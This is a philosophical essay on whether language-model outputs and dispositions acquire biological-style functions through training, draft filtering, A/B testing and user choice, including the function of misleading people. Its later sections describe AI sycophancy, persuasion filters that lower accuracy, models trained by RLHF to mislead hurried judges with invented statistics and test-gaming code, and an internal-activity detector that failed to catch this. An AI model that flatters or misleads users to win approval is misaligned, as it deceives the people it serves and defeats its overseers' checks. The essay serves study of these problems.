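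Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition, which Schwartz quotes, has five conditions. The function of a thing, m, is to do F if and only if:

1. m belongs to a family of things, T.
2. Members of T are parts of "biologically real systems" of some type, S.
3. The properties that members of T copy from one another include C, which may be one property or a cluster.
4. Things like m exist now partly because earlier members of T did well under selection "in the recent past", by adding to the fitness of systems of type S.
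5. Selection favoured those earlier members because they did F, and they did it through having C.

For a human heart, T is the family of hearts, S is human beings, F is pumping blood and C is the structure that lets a heart pump. Godfrey-Smith does not define "recent".

Griffiths uses the rate at which useless traits decay to determine which selection counts as recent. Animals that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations, because a useless organ still takes energy to grow. This can happen only if some animals are born with smaller eyes. Griffiths therefore defines an "evolutionarily significant time period" for a trait as a period in which, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect enough variants for the trait to decay significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness.

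A proximal selective explanation involves selection during the last such period, or selection that would have happened then if mutations had not been unexpectedly rare. On Griffiths's final definition, F is a function of trait i in systems of type S if and only if a proximal selective explanation of the current proportion of S's with i must include F as part of the fitness i gives them.

A trait is a vestige relative to a past function F if, for an evolutionarily significant period, it has not contributed to fitness by doing F. If that is true of all its past functions, it is simply a vestige. Griffiths finds vestiges in artifacts too, such as features of classical stone buildings that derive from building in wood, and the fish-hook shape of Maori pendants. People have not chosen these features for their original purpose in a long time, and the features survive as decoration.

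### Traits that last without recent selection

Selection needs variation, so if no bird of some species has recently hatched with worse feathers, selection cannot have recently favoured the species' feathers for flying. Godfrey-Smith's definition then implies that flight is not the feathers' function. Griffiths's definition avoids this result only if the lack of mutations was unexpected.

Schwartz thinks such cases could be common, because the most useful traits may also vary the least. Selection favours animals whose important organs develop normally despite mutations, since more of their offspring are healthy. He cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki inserted random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the more a trait mattered to fitness, the less it varied.

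Even where a trait varies, selection may keep it for some other effect. Birds with worse feathers, for example, might die of cold before they ever try to fly. Schwartz also describes biologists who were studying how a mouse gene called Syk helps produce B cells, a type of immune cell. When they bred mice without the gene, most died before or just after birth, apparently because blood vessels need it too. Selection may maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels, regardless of its role in immunity.

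Godfrey-Smith admitted that if traits last mainly through inertia, many claims about their functions will be false. He accepted that risk, but Schwartz considers it too great. Biologists seldom know whether selection has acted on a trait recently, so under Godfrey-Smith's definition they could rarely be sure that an organ counts as a heart.

His alternative, the continuing-usefulness theory, separates the history of selection from recent usefulness. A trait has the function of doing F if it meets two conditions:

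- At some time, perhaps long ago, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F contributed to fitness.
- By doing F, the trait has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of the organisms that have it.

Feathers meet both conditions even if they have not varied for a million years. Naked mole rats' eyes no longer see, so they fail the second condition.

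The philosopher Daniel Kraemer also raises the objection from lack of variation. In addition, he disputes several arguments for making selection part of the definition of a function, and suggests that some areas of biology don't need it. Anyone who agrees with him needs another way to tell functions from lucky benefits, but doesn't have to work out which selection came last.

### Frozen weights and changing drafts

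These definitions need some loosening to cover chatbots. Godfrey-Smith's second condition, taken literally, rules them out. Griffiths's definition is easier to extend because he already applies it to artifacts.

Griffiths's measure of time has no obvious value for a deployed model. Frozen weights have a mutation rate of zero, so no period would be long enough for a useless habit to decay. We could say that the period is infinite, in which case nothing that training selected for can become a vestige while the company keeps running the model. Or we could say that the measure doesn't apply. Griffiths allows for unexpectedly rare mutations, but this helps little because it is unclear how many mutations to expect in weights that the company has deliberately frozen.

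The measure works better for a series of model versions. Suppose a company makes five releases a year and tests ten candidates for each, and one candidate in twenty lacks a certain habit. On average, a candidate without the habit appears every two releases, or about every five months. One may be enough, because the company can copy it onto all its machines at once. If the habit is useless and uses resources, such as computing time to write extra sentences, it could disappear in less than a year.

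Drafts are at the other extreme, because they vary every time the model writes. If a scoring program stops favouring flattery, the share of selected drafts that are flattering falls at the next prompt, but only to the rate at which the model writes flattering drafts.

Schwartz's theory suits a frozen model better because it does not require recent variation. Flattery could have the function of pleasing people if preference training once favoured it because it pleased people, and if pleasing people has recently helped to keep the model in service. Both conditions must involve the same effect. If a filter delivers flattering drafts because they score highly, scoring highly can be their function only if selection has also favoured flattery for scoring highly. Preference training with a similar reward model might have done this.

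Schwartz's theory and the recency theory can have different implications for real models. OpenAI restored GG instead of an earlier version because of its technical abilities, not its flattery, so on a recency theory the decision did not renew any function the flattery had. On Schwartz's theory, GG's flattery could have kept a function it acquired in training as long as it continued to bring people back.

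### Different dates for different bearers

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and chooses it over another model in an A/B test in May. In October, a woman asks the model about quitting her job, and the system picks an admiring reply from four drafts. The most recent selection of the model is the one in May, because the October selection was among drafts and didn't change the model.

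Training acts on dispositions, meaning the model's tendencies to answer in certain ways. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues in these terms that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. The model's disposition to flatter therefore comes from training that ended in March. The version as a whole went through selection in May, and again whenever the company later considered replacing it. Flattering replies, as a recurring kind, went through selection that morning, and will again the next time someone asks for advice.

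So each bearer of a function has its own most recent selection. This also makes the recency theory less dramatic than it first appears. The October choice came after training, but it did not act on the disposition, so it does not replace the function that training gave the disposition.

The May test is different because choosing a version also chooses its dispositions, just as a biting fly that avoids a zebra helps to preserve the zebra's stripes. If the two candidates differed in how much they flattered, and that difference affected the result, then the disposition was also last selected for in May.

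### Flattery through four stages

Invented figures can show how much each stage can contribute. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of its drafts before preference training and 10% afterwards. The company then draws four drafts for each prompt and delivers the one rated highest by a scorer that always prefers flattery. Finally, users keep 90% of the flattering answers they read and 60% of the plain ones, and regenerate the rest. The right-hand column shows the results if the company had skipped preference training and changed nothing else.

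| Stage | Flattering share | Without preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before preference training | 2% | 2% |
| Drafts after preference training | 10% | 2% |
| Winners of best-of-4 | 34% | 8% |
| Answers that users keep | 44% | 11% |

Someone who thinks deployment matters most can point out that the share of flattering answers rises by 42 percentage points in all, 34 of them after training. Most of the flattering answers that people keep would have been plain if the company had delivered a single draft and offered no regenerate button. On this view, an account of training alone would leave out most of the explanation for what users see.

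Someone who thinks training matters most can reply that the model still flatters in only 10% of its drafts, however many millions of drafts the scorer picks. If the company turned off the filter and removed the button, users would get 10% flattery the same day. Programmers who use the same weights without the filter already get 10%. The later stages can also only select flattery that the model produces, so they would have no effect if it never flattered.

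Counting percentage points slightly understates the effect of training, because the later stages multiply the result of training. Training alone would give 10% and the later stages alone 11%, so their effects are about equal in this example. Together they give 44%, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

Both sides can be right because they explain different things. Training explains why the model tends to flatter as often as it does, while the filter and the users' choices explain why flattery is much more common among kept answers than among drafts. A function that came from these later stages would belong to flattering replies as a recurring kind, and would not change the function of the model's disposition to flatter.

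### Replacing, adding to and sustaining a function

When a later selection acts on the same bearer, it may replace the earlier function, maintain it, or add another. Griffiths takes an example of both addition and replacement from Darwin. In some primates, baring the teeth began as preparation for an attack and later acquired the function of expressing anger. In humans it only expresses anger, and it is a vestige relative to attack.

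Sustaining a function is probably the most common case in biology, since selection on an established trait usually just maintains it. Suppose preference training led a model to flatter people because raters enjoyed it, and the company later chose this version in an A/B test because users enjoyed the flattery too. The test gives the flattery no new function, because the flattery was selected for the same effect both times. On a recency theory the test still matters, because it provides a more recent reason why the flattery is there.

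Later selection can add a function to an earlier one. Suppose raters favoured answers ending with a question because the question helped clarify what the user wanted. In later A/B tests, versions that end with a question win, partly because people feel they should reply and so keep chatting. If these versions also win partly because the questions still clarify requests, the questions now have two functions. A question that kept someone chatting but clarified nothing would perform one function and fail at the other.

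It takes longer for a new function to replace an old one. Suppose an early chatbot repeats each user's question before answering, because this lets raters check that it has understood. Later versions understand almost everything, so repeating the question no longer affects how useful the answers are. For each release, the company tries some candidates that don't repeat the question, but users prefer the ones that do because those make them feel listened to. After enough releases, the habit is a vestige relative to its old function and has the new function of making users feel heard.

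Besides the new preference, ending the old function required selection for the old effect to lapse, and to stay lapsed while the company tested alternatives. Griffiths wants to prevent functions from "fluctuating wildly" with temporary changes in the environment. On his view, the few days HH was on general release before OpenAI restored GG would hardly be long enough to replace a function.

A filter on drafts can't cause this kind of replacement, even when it selects against a trait. Suppose the scorer in the four-stage example always preferred plain drafts. A flattering reply would win only if all four drafts flattered, which would happen once in 10,000 prompts. But the model would still flatter in 10% of its drafts. Unlike a blind cave fish, which does not regain its sight when moved into the light, the model would flatter users again as soon as the company removed the filter.

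The same habit can also be a vestige in one setting and not in another. Griffiths allows that a biological trait may be vestigial in only one of two populations. A company might offer identical weights in a chat app, where it regularly compares versions by how often users return, and in a service for programmers, where it compares them by how well they write code. If flattery no longer helps the model in the programming service, it could be a vestige there while keeping its function in the app. This requires treating the copies in the two services as separate populations, which is reasonable if the company chooses a version for each service separately.

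### Where philosophers look for a model's functions

Philosophers have discussed the functions of language models mostly to learn whether a model's words are about the world. On teleosemantic theories, an inner state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it. To say what a model represents, one must therefore find a history of selection that gave its inner states such functions.

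In the revised version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière find this history mainly in preference training. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of responses and always prefer the more truthful one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely. The process favours inner states that track the facts, because those states help the model give true answers. Tracking the facts becomes their function, even if the model still makes mistakes.

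Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. A model still predicts tokens after preference training, so in their account the training seems to add a function without replacing the old one.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. According to the paper, the inner features of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning "redirects representation toward human beliefs". This sounds more like replacing the earlier function. The two accounts might still be compatible, because a model could keep predicting tokens while its inner states came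 to represent something new, but they differ about what those states would represent. If raters all believe the same falsehood and reward it, a state that represents this falsehood is working properly if it is supposed to track their beliefs, but not if it is supposed to track the facts.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning, a late and relatively marginal stage of training, should decide whether a model's words mean anything, when it is not the reason models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a stage sets a new standard of success does not depend on how much it improves performance. The same reply could apply to deployment. In the four-stage example, regeneration raised the share of flattering outputs only from 34% to 44%, but the small size of that change does not settle whether regeneration gives anything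 a function.

They also imagine a model that goes through only pretraining and, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a model that has had preference training too. The first model lacks the functions that the second got from preference training. So identical weights can differ in function, like the hearts of Millikan's accidental double and the original person. By the same reasoning, weights could gain a function after training without changing, for example when a company chooses them over another version.

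Selection may even happen while a model is answering. Language models can learn a task from their prompt, which is known as in-context learning. For example, a user can supply a few English sentences with French translations, and the model translates the next one. According to one theory, the model carries out a kind of optimisation as it processes the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this could select activation patterns, the temporary values inside the network, that suit the task, without changing the weights. Any function such a pattern gained would be short-lived, since the pattern lasts only for that one piece of processing.

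If they are right, the most recent selection takes place inside the model, after the user has sent her message and before any draft is complete. It could depend on her earlier choices, because if she has kept several admiring replies, they remain in the transcript and the model might treat them as examples of what she wants. This is speculative, because it relies on one of several theories of in-context learning.

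A 2026 post about the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses systems that combine a language model with memory and tools, and whether the bearer of meaning in them is the base model, a planning module or the temporary state of the whole system. It suggests that different components may acquire their content through different histories. Components of the woman's chatbot could acquire their functions in the same way, since the weights, the version and the delivered replies each have their own history of selection.

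*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out another difference between training and natural selection: mutations are random, but training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Choosing among drafts is closer to natural selection in this respect, because the sampler produces variants at random and the scorer then picks one. But the chosen draft passes nothing on, whereas each training step builds on the one before.

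Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but denies that it connects a model to the world. Frogs that couldn't detect flies went hungry, so the world itself selected the frogs that could. A rater only reads some text and approves or disapproves, and the model receives only a number. The process therefore selects for adequate language, and any connection with the world derives from the raters. Cojocariu thinks this applies even more clearly to functions acquired in context.

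His objection is about meaning, and it leaves open whether selection gives a model other kinds of functions. He says that preference training selects for text that satisfies its evaluators. This is close to saying that the text's function is to satisfy them, and flattery would serve that function at least as well as truth.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. When someone needs to relax, it suggests stepping outside for fresh air, which would be fatal. The settlers' language soon adapts to their new conditions, but the model's associations start to change only when text written on Mars enters its training data.

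He does not consider what the settlers might do in the meantime. They would presumably reject the suggestion and ask for another, so the answers they kept would begin to suit Mars while the weights stayed as they were on Earth. Like the raters, the settlers would be judging text, but unlike the raters, they might have to follow the advice they chose.

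## When a selected answer has the function of misleading

The settlers on Mars can reject the advice about fresh air because they know that following it would kill them. People who ask a chatbot about tax, medicine or law often know too little to reject a false answer, and they may keep it because they believe it. Whether the answer has the function of misleading them depends on what counts as deception when nobody intends it, and on exactly why they kept the answer.

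### Deception without intent

Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin may also give the alarm because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator. Both calls mislead the group, but the second is only a mistake. A definition of deception has to distinguish the two without relying on intentions, which monkeys may not have.

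Biologists usually look at who gains and who loses. On their standard definition, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and if such signals regularly benefit the sender and harm the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a message m carries about a state of affairs q as

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

where P(q) is the probability of q before the message and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. The message carries misinformation if it makes something false more probable. Suppose the woman who asked about quitting also asks whether she could claim unemployment benefit straight away. She couldn't, but the reply says that she could. If this raises the probability she gives it from 40% to 80%, the reply carries log₂ 2, or one bit, of misinformation.

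Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that the definition of deception shouldn't mention gains and losses. A white lie can help the person who believes it, and someone who spreads a false rumour out of spite may damage their own reputation too. On their definition, something is deceptive if it succeeds in misinforming someone, or in keeping information from them, and has the function of doing so. The function can come from natural selection or from an intention, as with Bill Clinton's denial of an affair. The capuchin's honest mistake is not deceptive, since alarm calls of that sort exist because they have warned of real predators.

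Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real animal whose deception helps its victim or harms the animal itself, so they invented examples. Their case against the benefit condition therefore rests mostly on human lies, which are intentional. Still, dropping the condition makes the definition easier to apply to chatbots, since it is unclear how a reply could benefit.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), keeps the benefit condition. It defines an AI system's output as deceptive if the output gives someone a belief that differs from the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system.

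| Account | Must the sender benefit? | Must the receiver lose? | Must misleading explain why the signal exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard biological definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artiga and Paternotte | No | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, at least potentially | No | No, though they look for a learned pattern |

The accounts also differ about a model that is mistaken. If the model's internal states represent the woman as entitled to benefit, its reply matches its belief, so the reply does not deceive her by the survey's definition. By Artiga and Paternotte's definition, the reply could still deceive her, just as an insect's stripes can deceive predators although the insect has no beliefs about them.

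### Who is speaking

When a system filters its drafts, a model writes them, a scoring program picks one, and a company runs both. Chen and colleagues treat the model as the sender, but a frozen model gains nothing when a user believes one of its replies. A model version can gain in a looser sense if the company keeps it in service because users come back. The survey mentions outputs that raise usage figures and so influence which model a company deploys. The company's gain is much easier to identify because it receives the subscription fees.

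Griffiths describes the same split in biology. Galls grow on oak trees but result from selection on the genes of gall wasps, and they have a function for the wasp but none for the tree. Similarly, a model might produce misleading replies that have a function only for the company's service. The comparison is imperfect because wasps cause the galls to grow, whereas a filter only chooses among drafts that the model would have written anyway.

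A company could also deceive people without realising it. In Renaissance Venice, women used belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them look more attractive. One explanation is that wide pupils suggest sexual arousal, which nobody there would have known. If so, the women knew that belladonna made them more attractive but not that it did so by creating a false impression. Likewise, a company that tracks only return visits may know that a model brings people back without knowing that it does so by misleading them.

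On Artiga and Paternotte's account, we can tell that a reply is deceptive without knowing who benefits. Identifying the sender matters more for deciding who is responsible.

### The pigeon breeders' mistake

Griffiths describes pigeon breeders who chose birds with long tails because they wrongly believed that long tails added speed. Griffiths gives the tails two functions because there are two ways to explain the breeders' choice. As artefacts, the tails have the function of adding speed, since that is what the breeders imagined they did. As a biological trait, they have the function of fooling breeders, because natural selection can only favour a trait for something it actually does, and the tails actually convinced breeders that they were useful.

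Suppose the first answer tells the woman that she would have to wait for benefit. She regenerates it and gets an answer saying she could claim at once, which she keeps because she thinks it is correct. By Griffiths's reasoning, the new answer's function is to inform her if we go by her purposes, but to convince her if we go by what the answer actually did. It has convinced her but failed to inform her.

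However, true answers convince people too. Long tails never help a pigeon, so a tail can impress breeders only by fooling them, but confident answers about benefits, as a kind, may stay in use mainly because most of them are right. If we narrowed the kind to only the false ones, convincing someone would always mean misleading them, but the same approach would turn every error into deception, including the capuchins' honest mistakes. To show that misleading is the function, we need evidence that the false belief helped the answer to succeed.

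The analogy has another gap, because the woman's answer has no offspring. A long-tailed pigeon passes its tail on to its chicks, so the tails that fooled breeders last year help explain why this year's pigeons have long tails. Her answer only stays in the conversation, which might be enough to give it a function on Garson's theory but not on Roloff's.

Artiga and Paternotte would probably have doubts about a single answer too. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes many animals misuse a signal. They call this a collective error because the misuse did not spread because of its effects, and they say a trait needs time to become deceptive. A false answer that has convinced one person once seems more like the mutation than the pigeon's tail.

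The answer could still have descendants within the conversation. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that later replies sometimes repeat a false claim from earlier ones. If the claim was there to repeat because the woman accepted it, the repeated claim is a little like the tail a chick inherits.

### A test with informed judges

The false answer about benefits may also have been the friendlier of the two. The woman might have kept it because it misled her, or only because she liked its tone. In Sober's terms, both cases involve selection of a false answer, but only the first involves selection for misleading.

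One test is to offer the same answers to people who already know the rules on benefits. If they keep the false answer as often as everyone else, a false belief cannot be the reason people keep it. If they keep it much less often, its success depends on readers not knowing the rules.

Even then, the error may have given the answer no advantage. Uninformed readers might keep true and false answers equally often if both are friendly. So the test should also include a true answer that is equally friendly. These invented figures show the percentage of readers who keep each answer.

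| What explains the false answer's success | True answer, uninformed readers | False answer, uninformed readers | False answer, informed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tone, with an unnoticed error | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| The false belief | 60% | 80% | 30% |

If tone alone explains the result, people don't mind the error, just as they may enjoy a compliment they know is exaggerated. If readers merely fail to notice the error, it doesn't count against the answer, but it gives the answer no advantage over a true one. The false answer does better than the true one only in the last row, and only among people who believe it, perhaps because it is good news about money. Someone who accepts that retention can give answers functions could then say that such answers have the function of misleading readers.

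A camouflaged moth does better than a conspicuous one because it goes unnoticed. A false answer whose error goes unnoticed does no better than a true answer, so the comparison with camouflage doesn't show that the error is deceptive. If all the available answers were wrong, however, the answer whose error was hardest to spot would have an advantage, and hiding the error could be part of its function.

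An answer's tone can be part of how it misleads. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a 2025 paper, reviews experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to check an answer, and in which first-person hedging reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. A confident tone may therefore succeed by making an answer seem reliable, which misleads users if the confidence is unjustified.

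### A filter for persuasion

Reward models usually score drafts for general quality, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n sampling to select for persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports their three experiments with about 42,000 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. They rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

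To build the filter, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the participant received the one predicted to change their opinion most.

With two open Llama models, conversations shifted opinions by 7.3 points without the filter, and the filter added another 2.3. The filter also reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion, possibly because their drafts varied less.

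The filter had a small effect on accuracy, and the study's larger losses came from training and prompting. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, but its proportion of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the prompt told the March version to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them clearly more persuasive.

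Hackenburg and colleagues also examined whether inaccuracy caused the persuasion or merely came with it. The more persuasive conditions tended to contain more factual claims, and the filter added about one claim per conversation with the Llama models. When the team controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. In another condition, telling the larger Llama model to make up information raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make the model more persuasive.

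These results suggest that selection favored answers for making many claims, and that false claims were a side effect. However, the experiment with made-up information was a weak test, because the rise in inaccuracy was so small that its effect might have been undetectable.

It is more plausible that the filtered replies have the function of persuading people than that ordinary best-of-n winners have the function of pleasing users. The scorer was trained on replies that had changed people's opinions, so past persuasion helps explain why it later selected similar replies. But a reply can persuade people without misleading them. Across all the experiments, about four in five claims were accurate, and people can change their political opinions for good reasons.

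A scorer can also favour agreement regardless of truth. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, a 2026 paper, uses a toy judge that gives +1 to a reply that confirms the user's belief, true or false, and 0 to a polite correction. This judge selects for validation, and errors are a by-product when the user is wrong. An informed scorer would choose differently, as the ideal truthful scorer in Sharma and colleagues' experiment did.

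### Hurried and thorough judges

A training experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comes close to comparing informed and uninformed judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reward models that imitated human judgements scored the answers. The reward for programs depended only on passing the two simplest tests, because the student judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

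The judges then assessed outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The team checked the verdicts against answers that several people had chosen without a time limit and, for the programs, against much larger sets of tests.

After training, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. On the question task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for that task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

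The trained models' errors were harder to spot. In one case, a model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full tests, compared with 58% for an untrained model's program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the original training favoured some features of answers because they made errors look right. An invented statistic can support a wrong answer only if the reader believes it, so its function is plausibly to mislead.

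Any such function came from training, and the models were small even for 2024. But a company that used the same shallow rewards to choose among finished drafts would probably favour similar features without changing the model's weights.

### What users keep

Users often resemble the hurried judges, and recent experiments show that they readily accept wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a study of 310 people in which anyone in the AI group who asked for advice received a wrong answer written in advance. People with access to this advice hardly ever said they didn't know. In a later study, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. These stakes made people more willing to withhold an answer, but less so if they had AI advice.

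These participants were not choosing between a true answer and a false one, so the study does not show that false answers have an advantage. To test whether they do, a company could give a random half of its users the relevant facts before they choose between two answers. It could also ask users afterwards whether they noticed any errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) asks its participants how often their advisor was wrong and whether they think someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. Giving the facts to a random half would be more reliable than asking about errors afterwards, because people who notice errors may also differ in other ways.

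For the admiring reply about quitting, the relevant facts would include the woman's savings and her rent. If she would have kept the reply even with those figures in front of her, she probably just enjoyed the praise. If she would have asked for another reply, her choice to keep the first one depended on what she had overlooked. Even then, we would need to know whether she would have kept an equally warm reply that mentioned the rent.

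### What a company copies

A company that misreads its own measurements is in much the same position as the pigeon breeders, and it does copy the version it chooses. Suppose its staff take higher ratings as a sign that a new version is more accurate, when it has only become more convincing, and they copy it onto thousands of machines. As an artefact, the version has the function of giving accurate answers. But the company copied it because it fooled people, including the company's own staff, into believing its answers were accurate. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by eye can be fooled in this way.

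If the company uses return visits instead, it needs a different test. It could repeat the earlier A/B test, in which the new version's return rate was two points higher, but show a random half of each group a short correction beside any false answer. If the new version still led by two points among people who saw corrections, its advantage would come from something other than uncorrected errors, such as its manner. If the gap disappeared, the advantage would have depended on those errors.

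Without such a comparison, good ratings and return visits don't show whether an answer misled people. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, for example, may have done well on both because it misled people or just because they liked being flattered.

The case would be simpler if staff learned that false answers were bringing people back and kept the version for that reason, because misleading people would then be part of what the company intended.

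### Popular errors and innocent models

Contrary to one objection, this approach does not turn every popular error into deception. Suppose a chatbot says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and users approve because they have heard this before. If they would approve just as often of an equally familiar truth, being false gave the answer no advantage, so misleading users is not its function.

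Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that happen to benefit a system from errors that it exploits. They look for three signs of exploitation: the error becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. An invented reference that happens to impress one reader shows at most the third sign.

Some popular errors still count as deception. If false good news about benefits is regularly selected over the truth because people believe it, it is deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's account once it has a suitable history of selection, even if nobody planned it. They accept that their definition may identify cases of deception people had overlooked.

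They also argue that deception can be a function even though deceptive signals tend to stop working when they become too common, because a trait can have a function without spreading through a whole population. Chatbots' false answers would probably also stop misleading people if they became too common, since people believe them partly because so many of the other answers are true.

Another objection is that we learn little about a model from an output's misleading function if the model has no disposition to mislead. Suppose a filter selects for false good news, but the model writes it no more often than other mistakes. The misleading function would then come from the filter, and it would be wrong to blame the model.

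The objection is right about the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy without changing the weights of the Llama models, so the drop is not evidence that the models are disposed to mislead. Looking inside the model would not help either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such detectors had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. Since a filter does not alter the model, such a detector would have even less to find.

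But people receive the filtered replies, and anyone who tested only the unfiltered model would miss how the filter changes those replies. The objection also doesn't apply when a company chooses between whole versions of a model. If one version wins because people believe its false answers, the company copies the disposition to write such answers when it copies the weights.
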